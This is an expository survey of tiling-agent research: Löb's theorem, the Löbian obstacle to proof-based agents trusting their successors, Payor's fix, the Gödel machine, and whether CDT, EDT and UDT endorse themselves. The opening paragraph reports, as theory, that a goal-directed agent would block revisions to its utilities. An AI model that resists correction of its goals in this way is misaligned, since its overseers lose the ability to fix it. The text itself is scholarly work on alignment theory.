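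A realistic agent that cared only about kettles and bicycles would have a reason to block any revision that would make its choices worse by its present utilities. It would accept such revisions only if Goertzel's metagoals were part of what it already valued. Its goal would then refer to its own goals, and the theorem of Everitt and colleagues would no longer apply.

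## Why an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting its successor

An agent that judges every change by its present goal has to work out which successors would serve that goal. Somebody who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. Likewise, an agent that could predict all of its successor's actions could check each one in advance, but would gain little except speed by building the successor. According to the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent should be able to approve a cleverer successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The agent has to rely on general facts, such as that the successor will check each action for safety before taking it.

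Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to make this kind of approval precise in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agents take an action only after proving that it meets some standard. They found that, in the most straightforward version, such an agent can't approve a successor of the same design. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

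### Proofs about proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement.

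Kurt Gödel showed how to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Give every statement and every proof its own code number. Whether proof number m proves statement number n is then a question of arithmetic. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* accordingly defines "statement n is provable" as "there is a number m that codes a proof of it". For a theory T, let □A mean "T proves A". If T includes PA, three conditions hold:

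- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Axiom K: T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- Axiom 4: T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It would be natural to want T to prove □A → A for every statement A, since this just says that T's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent theory:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

So T can vouch for its proofs of A only if it can prove A anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's method lets us write L so that T proves it equivalent to "□L → A". Suppose T also proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

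1. □L → □(□L → A), because L implies □L → A (Necessitation and Axiom K)
2. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 1 by Axiom K
3. □L → □□L, by Axiom 4
4. □L → □A, from lines 2 and 3
5. □L → A, from line 4 and the supposition that □A → A
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L
7. □L, from line 6 by Necessitation
8. A, from lines 5 and 7

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to "T never proves that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

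### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that also uses T and follows the same rule. T proves, among other things, that setting off a certain bomb is not safe. The agent's reasoning goes wrong as follows:

1. Before building the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
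2. It can't predict the successor's actions, but it has read the successor's program. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes action b, then □(b is safe).
3. To conclude that b is safe, it needs □(b is safe) → b is safe. Since b could be anything, it needs this for every action.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for every action, then T proves that every action is safe, including setting off the bomb.
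5. T also proves that setting off the bomb is not safe, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent agent therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, although the successor is exactly as careful as the agent. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, assume the same three conditions. If agents in these models can form sentences like L, the models become inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

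The difficulty is smaller if the second machine only searches for proofs and doesn't act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine whose assistant searches for proofs in T and reports when it finds one. When the assistant reports that T proves A, the machine still can't conclude A. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. An easy remedy is to let the machine act on □A, the statement that T proves A, whenever it may act on A.

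That remedy doesn't cover every case. T can prove that, for every number n, T proves "n does not code a proof that 0 = 1". (Either a calculation confirms this, or T is inconsistent and proves everything.) But T can't prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would mean proving its own consistency. A machine that needs the general statement before it may act would therefore be unable to act, even though it knows that it could prove every instance.

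Weaver's solution adds the concept of a statement being "assertible", which roughly means that it has a perfect justification. The axioms allow a step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. The enlarged theory proves that everything it proves is assertible, and the machine may act on either A or the assertibility of A. If the original theory is sound, the enlarged one is consistent. This solves the problem for the assistant, but a successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, because the first machine has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make.

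### Chains of theories

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Logicians can define infinite levels above all the numbered ones, but starting there doesn't help, because any descent through the levels ends after finitely many steps.

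Each step down also loses theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA together with the axiom that PA's theorems are true can prove it for all heights. An agent that gives up the added axiom can therefore no longer prove that the player always wins.

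Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite chain of theories. They started from a simpler version, in which each theory Tₙ has an axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. This version is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ can show that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. T₀ would then prove that everything it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent theory.

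They blocked this argument by adding a condition to the axiom, so that it applies only if n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T₀ can check the condition for any particular n but can't prove it for all n, so it can't raise all the indices. The new theories are consistent, and none of them falls below a chosen level of strength. But T₀ can still prove that the old argument would work if the condition always held, so it proves that the condition fails for some n. This means it proves that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

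Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a better chain, built with Paul Christiano, that contains no falsehoods. Each theory in it proves the next one sound only for statements of a simple form. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give a result that explains why some restriction is needed. No computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. (Roughly, a theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …".) If each sound theory in the chain proved the next one sound for all statements, the chain would be such a sequence.

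### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

Another method in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent and all its successors use the same theory. The theory has a constant κ, and its axioms don't specify which of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on κ is. It also has a weakened axiom of trust:

If κ > 0 and the theory proves A, then A is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.

The theory can't prove that κ is greater than zero, so it can't use this axiom to prove outright that its own proofs are sound. We can also check that the theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is 5, which makes the new axiom true when κ is 6. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the axioms are true for any whole number κ.

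The agent now acts if it can prove that the action will keep things safe for κ steps. If its successor follows the same rule, it will have proved before each action that things stay safe for the next κ steps. From this the agent can conclude only that they stay safe for κ − 1 steps. But the agent acts one step earlier, so if that step is also safe, the total is κ steps, as its own rule requires. (If κ is 0, the rule requires nothing.) The agent can therefore build the successor, and the successor can build another for the same reason.

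Because κ can be any number, someone reasoning from outside the theory can conclude that the chain stays safe for as long as it lasts, but the agent itself can't. It is also unclear what a reasonable agent would take κ to stand for. Weaver's method for successors that act is similar but uses an infinite decreasing sequence of constants. Natural numbers can't decrease forever, so he suggests thinking of the first constant as some unspecified, very large number. He doubts that the problem as posed has a more standard solution.

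### Putting off the button

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that compares expected utilities. The agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid; otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. If T is sound, the agent never does worse in expectation than the fallback, however unreliable the suggester is.

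The proposed action may be to rewrite the agent into a new one with the same design. To justify this, the agent needs an axiom that whatever the successor's theory proves is true. But if both agents use the same theory T, then by Löb's theorem this axiom would let T prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so the successor would accept any suggestion.

Fallenstein and Soares also show what is wrong with the axiom through an informal example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button itself or leave its program unchanged and face the same choice the next day. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait. The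 agent reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't complete this argument, so it presses the button today. In this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake, and a good way around the obstacle must also prevent that mistake.

Their partial repair uses the sound chain that Fallenstein and Christiano built. An agent using Tₙ can trust a successor using Tₙ₊₁ on statements of the form "at every time t, some condition holds", where a computer can check the condition at each t. This includes "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t" but not "Somebody will press the button one day", which no amount of waiting could prove false. The index rises with each rewrite instead of falling, so the agent can rewrite itself indefinitely.

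A comparison of expected utilities doesn't obviously have this form, but discounting makes it possible to restate it that way. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1, and the days have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An action is at least as good as the fallback if and only if, for any two days, what the action has earned by the first day plus the most it could still earn is at least what the fallback has earned by the second day. If the action is worse, this condition fails for some particular pair of days. For example, if the fallback earns 1 every day and the action earns nothing, then after two days the action can still earn at most 1/4, but the fallback has earned 1/2 after one day. Discounting doesn't help the agent with the button, because its goal is to have the button pressed at some time, however late, and no discounted sum of rewards that can each be calculated from finitely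 many days' events could represent that goal.

### Would you accept this successor?

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), a blog post by cousin_it, reduces the problem to a small puzzle. Somebody asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or, after showing it the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it loses. X can consult an oracle that reveals whether PA proves a given statement.

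All the programs in the table say yes to chocolate. They differ in which successors they accept.

| X accepts Y if | Does X win? | Does X accept itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | No |
| Y has exactly the same code as X | Yes | Yes, but nothing else |
| PA proves that Y wins | Yes | No |
| PA proves that if X wins, then Y wins | No | Yes, and every other program |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes, and many variants |

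The program that accepts provable winners refuses itself because of the Löbian obstacle. If X instead accepts any program Y for which PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins", then X accepts itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. But let R be a program that refuses chocolate. If PA proves that X loses, then PA also proves "if X wins, then R wins", so X accepts R and loses. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(X loses) → X loses. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X loses, so X accepts R and every other program.

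Counting steps avoids this. A program loses in one step by refusing chocolate, in two steps by accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y can't lose in n steps if X can't. X can't lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. Since PA is sound, no successor X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then no successor it accepts can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for every n.

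Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, found another way to repair the program that accepts provable winners. Call a program good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only good programs. (To avoid a circular definition, Payor spells this out as a condition on every finite chain of successors.) The program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. Before it could accept itself, PA would have to prove, for every Y:

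□(Y is good) → Y is good

Löb's theorem would then let PA prove that the program R, which refuses chocolate, is good. But PA also proves that R is not good, so PA would be inconsistent.

Payor's repair changes what the program has to prove. Call a program reliable if it says yes to chocolate and PA proves that each successor it accepts is reliable. This definition also mentions itself, but only inside a statement about what PA proves, which Gödel's method allows. The new program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is reliable. Before it can accept itself, PA has to prove, for every Y:

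□(Y is reliable) → □(Y is reliable)

This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. It still refuses R. To see that it wins, take any successor it accepts. PA proves that this successor is reliable. Because PA is sound, the successor says yes to chocolate, and PA proves that each program the successor accepts is reliable too. The same reasoning applies to those programs. We can use the soundness of PA in this argument, but the program can't prove it. The program can prove only that each new successor will come with a proof.

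Löb's theorem implies that all properties fitting Payor's definition are provably equivalent. A commenter who had worried that programs using different properties would refuse each other withdrew the objection for this reason. A limitation is that the program refuses a slightly more trusting relative, which accepts Y if PA proves that PA proves that Y is reliable. For the program to accept this relative, PA would have to prove □□(Y is reliable) → □(Y is reliable) for every Y. When Y is R, Löb's theorem would turn this into a proof that PA is inconsistent. Payor calls the method brittle because of this limitation, and notes that somebody had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

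The method also fails for a goal that the agent can put off. Suppose a program counts as reliable if it either presses the button or leaves the job to a successor that PA proves is reliable. A program that always leaves the job to itself is reliable if and only if PA proves that it is. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, so the program counts as reliable even though it never presses the button. The chocolate version avoids this problem because every program in the chain has to output yes itself.

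### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, an earlier design described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), uses proofs to maximise expected utility. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. When it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing with the old code, it switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

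Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms are consistent. Continuing with the old code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so if switching now is better than continuing, it is also better than waiting for any of those rewrites. "Globally optimal" therefore means only that switching is better than waiting for the present searcher to find another program, and the new program may not be the best possible. In a relaxed version, the machine switches if doing so is at least as good as continuing. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in either version the machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one.

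Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't justify rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, because it can't prove those axioms consistent. They add that it can't prove any other action strictly better than continuing to search for proofs, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it might happen to find a faulty proof in favour of an excellent policy and adopt that policy.

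Their second argument has exceptions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine would get the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program has a long set-up phase that earns nothing. No policy it might find later could make up for the reward it loses by waiting, whether or not its axioms are consistent, so it can prove that it should start pressing the lever now. But the new program only presses a lever, so the machine can predict everything it will do. The obstacle remains for successors that will make decisions their builder can't foresee.

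### What proof can and cannot cover

Few facts about the physical world can be proved. Fallenstein and Soares accept this but argue that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it when seeking very high confidence in its next version. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI's recent success came from a shift away from logic towards statistical learning, and that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents, unlike the Gödel machine, do not maximise utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem does not directly block agents that reason with probabilities. However, Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system in which the procrastination paradox returned.

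These methods let an agent that does use proof approve an endless line of successors without predicting their actions, even if the successors are faster or much better at finding proofs. None of the methods lets an agent approve a successor whose axioms prove everything the agent's own axioms prove and also prove that the agent's axioms are sound. An agent that could prove such a successor's axioms sound could also prove its own axioms sound, and by Löb's theorem its own axioms would then be inconsistent.

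## Which decision theories endorse themselves

An agent that avoids the Löbian obstacle may still want to rewrite itself because it calculates that another way of making decisions would do better. Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, so they use tiling as a test of rationality, which the two most popular decision theories fail.

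### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both multiply utilities by probabilities and add up the results. They differ in which probabilities they use. If s ranges over the states of the world that the agent's act can't affect, an act a is worth:

CDT: Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

EDT: Σ P(s given a) × u(a, s)

EDT treats the act as evidence about the state. CDT counts only what the act would bring about.

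In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard problem on which these theories disagree, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor that is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

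Suppose the agent's utility is the money it gets. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. Under CDT, the contents are already fixed. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are, so a CDT agent takes both.

Now suppose that the predictor won't read the agent's program until tomorrow, and somebody offers to rewrite the program today. The rewrite would cause a different prediction, and CDT does count that effect. A causal agent would calculate that it would get $990,000 on average if it became a one-boxer and $11,000 if it stayed as it is, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite.

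If the predictor had already read the program, the causal agent would pay nothing for a rewrite, because a rewrite could no longer affect the money. It therefore wants a successor that takes one box if the predictor reads its program after the rewrite and both boxes if the predictor read it before, so the successor follows neither CDT nor EDT.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT has no reason to change in Newcomb's problem, but it does in a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin, and the agent knows the rules. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so. A policy of paying is worth:

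0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

A policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But an agent that has seen heads knows it can no longer get the $100, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. Before the toss, both would pay up to $45 to commit themselves to paying if the coin lands heads.

An agent that foresees its own refusal never makes a plan it later breaks, so by the usual philosophical definition its choices are consistent over time. It would still rewrite itself before the coin toss if it could. Threats raise the same difficulty. A policy of retaliating may deter attacks, but once an attack has happened, retaliating only leaves the agent worse off, so agents that follow CDT or EDT can't make the threat credible.

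Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. It judges every response by the agent's prior, so it pays the $10.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | After heads | Most it would pay beforehand to be rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Refuses | $979,000 for Newcomb, $45 for the coin |
| EDT | Takes one box | Refuses | Nothing for Newcomb, $45 for the coin |
| UDT | Takes one box | Pays | Nothing for either |

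Updateless agents don't ignore evidence, since a policy can give different responses to different observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The agent watches some practice tosses before the toss that counts. Suppose that on tails the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. If p is the chance of heads in the light of the practice tosses, paying is worth:

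−10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 110p

This is positive if p is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine practice tosses bring p to exactly 10/11, and a tenth brings it to 11/12, so a UDT agent refuses to pay after ten heads.

The answer changes if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and hands over the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The probability of ten heads in ten tosses is 1/11. Agreeing to pay in that case costs 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83 on average. It also adds 1/11 to the chance of getting $100 on tails, which is worth 1/11 × 1/2 × $100 = $4.55. UDT therefore pays however the practice tosses land. It acts as if it had updated on the practice tosses only when the predictor also takes them into account.

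### Two versions of UDT

Let V(π) be the agent's expected utility, by its prior, given that it follows policy π. Let V(o→a) be its expected utility given that it responds to observation o with action a, and V(o→a, o′→a′) the same with a response to another observation added. Dai's two versions of UDT are then:

UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a with the highest V(o→a)

UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest V(π), and follow it

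Dai introduced the second version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2010 because an agent using the first, UDT 1.0, can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

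If the agent thinks that its other choice is red with probability r, then red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r). UDT 1.0 therefore presses red whenever r is above 2/3, and may do so in both rounds. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green. (UDT 1.0 would also press green if the agent couldn't tell the rounds apart, because a single response would then settle both choices.)

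### Four theorems

In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action fixes in advance how the agent will respond to certain observations. Every such action has a look-alike, which appears identical from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron. For any policy π, eff(π) is a policy that looks the same from outside but involves no self-modification. It replaces each self-modifying action with its look-alike and itself specifies the responses that the modification would have forced.

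Their Policy Fairness assumption is that only outward behaviour affects utility:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then V(π₁) = V(π₂)

Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). To prove this, take any self-modifying policy π. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Policy Fairness then gives V(eff(π)) = V(π). So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy that does not modify the agent.

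The theorem is easy to prove because a single calculation settles every response in advance. The Vingean principle concerns agents that have to rely on later decisions they can't foresee, and this agent never has to. UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, so the remaining theorems are about that version.

Theorem 2 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, each of its responses must also look at least as good when judged alone:

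if V(π) ≥ V(π_actual), then V(o→π(o)) ≥ V(o→π_actual(o)) for every o

The red and green buttons can violate Policy Coordination, since green may look worse in each round even though pressing it twice is best. If Policy Coordination holds, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the policy eff(π_actual) is as good as the actual policy, so by Policy Coordination each of its responses is at least as good as the actual response. None of its responses is self-modifying. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying too, since the agent trusts itself only because of an assumption that its decisions are good.

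Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion by having the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Let m be a self-modifying action available at o, and m̂ its look-alike. The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. Limited Self-Modification: m forces exactly one response, at a different observation, and can't force a further self-modification. In symbols, m sets ō→ā, where ō ≠ o and ā is not self-modifying.
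2. Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway. In symbols, V(o→m) = V(o→m̂, ō→ā).
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: let B be the description "whichever response to ō belongs to the best pair of responses". Relying on B is worth at least as much as the best specific pair, even if the agent doesn't know which response B picks out. In symbols, max over a of V(o→a, ō→B) ≥ max over a and a′ of V(o→a, ō→a′).
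4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response to ō that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair. In symbols, P(B = the a′ with the highest V(ō→a′)) = 1.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though not of what UDT 1.0 will recommend. In symbols, P(response to ō = the a′ with the highest V(ō→a′)) = 1.

The proof is a chain that starts with the value of modifying and ends with the value of not modifying. Throughout, a is an action that isn't self-modifying.

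1. V(o→m) = V(o→m̂, ō→ā), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the value of the best specific pair, since m̂ and ā are one such pair.
3. That is at most the highest V(o→a, ō→B), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. By Action Coordination, B can be replaced with "whichever response to ō looks best alone".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will respond in that way, so mentioning it adds nothing. This leaves the highest V(o→a).

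Suppose the agent will choose between the two doors tomorrow and can solder "left" into its circuits today. Soldering is worth 5.4, the value of the left door. By the chain, leaving its circuits alone is worth at least 5.4.

Theorem 4, an earlier variant, replaces the third and fourth assumptions. Its Faith in Argmax applies to one response at a time: given any specific response o′→b, the description "whichever response to o is then best" is worth at least as much as the best specific response. In symbols, V(o→best, o′→b) ≥ max over a of V(o→a, o′→b). Naive Action Coordination says that the agent is certain that learning o′→b wouldn't change which response to o is best:

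P(the a with the highest V(o→a, o′→b) = the a with the highest V(o→a)) = 1

The button example shows that Naive Action Coordination is a stronger condition than Action Coordination. An agent that learned its other choice was red would want to press red, and one that learned it was green would want to press green, so Naive Action Coordination always fails. Action Coordination holds if the agent is optimistic enough to press green without learning its other choice.

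### How much the assumptions exclude

Any such theorem needs some fairness assumption, because an environment could punish agents for keeping their design. Demski and colleagues count it as fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in Python. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are fair in this sense, because the predictor responds only to what the agent does or would do, but the host who rewarded contestants for being equally happy with every outcome was unfair.

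Fairness can also fail when nobody punishes anything. Suppose the agent will later play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector with 0 for the other player). By then the agent will have changed so much that its choice is no evidence about the other player's, and it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 30%. Waiting and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. But the other player reasons much as the agent does today, so if the agent modifies itself now to ensure that it will cooperate, there is an 80% chance that the other player will cooperate too. That raises the expected payoff to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the agent modifies itself.

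This could matter in practice. A person's decision to program a machine to act in a certain way may resemble other people's decisions, while the machine's own decision a thousand years later may resemble those of other machines. Defenders of UDT can reply that the theorems are sanity checks, showing that the theory behaves well in easier cases. That is a reasonable use for the theorems, but they don't establish what a real agent would do.

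Faith in Joint Argmax is also a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent with limited computing power may not be sure which door its own calculation will select. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the calculation will select the right door, and that the right door would still be worth only 5.0. Relying on the calculation is then worth 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 5.36, so the agent would rather solder in "left", which is worth 5.4.

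*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier sketch of a tiling proof, relied on a similar condition. It required the expected utility of "I take an action" to equal the expected utility of the specific action the agent will take. CDT violates this in a game where the agent picks heads or tails and wins a point if a powerful predictor fails to foresee the choice. The agent keeps losing, sees each time that the other choice would have won, and learns to pick at random. It comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each but "I take an action" at 0, whereas EDT values all three at 0.

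Exploration is also a problem for the sketch. Its proof fails if the agent sometimes tries actions that look inferior, but an agent that never tries them has no sound basis for estimating their consequences.

### Beliefs for agents with limited computation

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about what a calculation will favour. A Dutch book argument lets the bookmaker use every logical consequence of what the agent believes. An agent that hasn't worked out the trillionth digit of pi would lose money to a bookmaker who has, but this loss isn't evidence that the agent is irrational.

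Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a weaker standard, logical induction, in 2016. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a logical inductor prices mathematical sentences each day as if they were stocks, while a slow process proves theorems. The prices serve as probabilities. The inductor must set them so that no polynomial-time trader (roughly, one whose strategy is quick to compute) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

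Suppose a share pays a dollar if a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the inductor prices such shares at 20 cents for digits it hasn't had time to calculate. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who kept selling these shares would gain about 10 cents on each on average, and the total gain would grow without limit. The inductor therefore can't make this mistake forever, but it may make it for a very long time, since the requirement limits only its long-run behaviour.

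Logical inductors can form sensible beliefs about their own future beliefs, which the tiling proofs need. But Demski and colleagues explain why no good tiling theorem for UDT has followed:

- UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Choosing by them would be arbitrary.
- A policy needs a list of possible observations. When an agent changes its mind by thinking, the "observation" is its whole new set of beliefs, and a sentence that lists all the day's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced.
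- The agent also has to estimate what would happen if it responded to one of those enormous observations in a particular way.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a way round the problem of length. His construction assigns prices to the very long sentences so that each day's change in prices is a Bayesian update on learning the new price list. Today's price for a sentence must then equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices. This condition has the same form as van Fraassen's reflection principle, but an agent certain that its prices will never change also meets it, so the construction needs further requirements. Demski and colleagues suggest some and conjecture, without proof, that they would be enough. An earlier version of UDT for logical inductors, which Demski and Martín Soto built in 2023, didn't produce a tiling theorem either.

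### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski describes this change in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) and calls it an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated draft on a personal website, relaxes the assumption about faith by letting the agent undervalue its unknown future choice by some amount ε. Since the proof uses the assumption only once, the agent then values modifying itself at most ε more than staying as it is. In the door example, the agent valued its future choice at 5.36 instead of 5.4, so it would gain at most 0.04 by soldering.

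The draft then argues that ε shrinks to zero on average if the agent faces the same situation repeatedly and learns from the results. One version of the argument assumes that the agent's responses to the two observations are independent. The other drops this assumption and instead has the agent commit to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though ever more rarely. Both versions still assume Fairness and Limited Self-Modification.

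An average that shrinks to zero does not guarantee that an agent keeps its design. An agent that preferred to rewrite itself only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would satisfy the result, because those days make up a vanishing share of the total, but a single permanent rewrite would end the old design. Trying every combination is also a poor idea if some of them do lasting damage.

Demski has also been working with Anson Berns on when one logical inductor should trust another, using AI models to develop the mathematics and the proof checker Lean to verify it. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes the work as unfinished. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal theorem statements, and had several times found large gaps between what the English version claimed and what Lean had verified. The agents in this work take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignore updatelessness,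 so closing those gaps would not produce a tiling theorem for UDT.

### Whether an agent should be updateless

Someone who favours CDT or EDT can accept all the calculations above. On one view, similar to one the philosopher William MacAskill has expressed, the theories are answers to different questions. CDT and EDT evaluate acts for an agent already in a particular situation, while UDT ranks policies for all the situations the agent might have been in. On this view, an agent that wants money and has seen heads gains none by paying $10, so it can be right to refuse even if it accepts that a policy of paying was better before the toss.

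Another objection is that updateless agents give up some of the benefits of learning. Demski concedes in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". Good's theorem on free information doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that observing something changes nothing else. That assumption fails when a predictor responds to how the agent would use the information.

Suppose the predictor uses whether the trillionth digit of pi is even instead of a coin flip. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit wants to commit to paying, but one that has may see no point. This seems to give updateless agents a reason to avoid doing mathematics. Yudkowsky replies that they can learn the digit and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted.

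Soto accepts this but thinks that the problem remains. The agent's prior has to determine which facts will affect its actions before the agent has learned much. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both go straight, each gets −10. A driver who waits to see what the other does can be exploited by one who commits to going straight. If each driver's prior gives a 90% chance that the other will swerve when faced with a commitment, committing has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5. Both commit, and they crash. Further thought might have corrected their priors, but each had a reason to commit before thinking further.

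One compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. This never discourages clear thinking, though it loses money when the predictor uses a digit of pi. Open-minded updatelessness, a more general compromise, allows some changes to the prior without fully updating on the evidence, but nobody has yet worked out which changes to allow.
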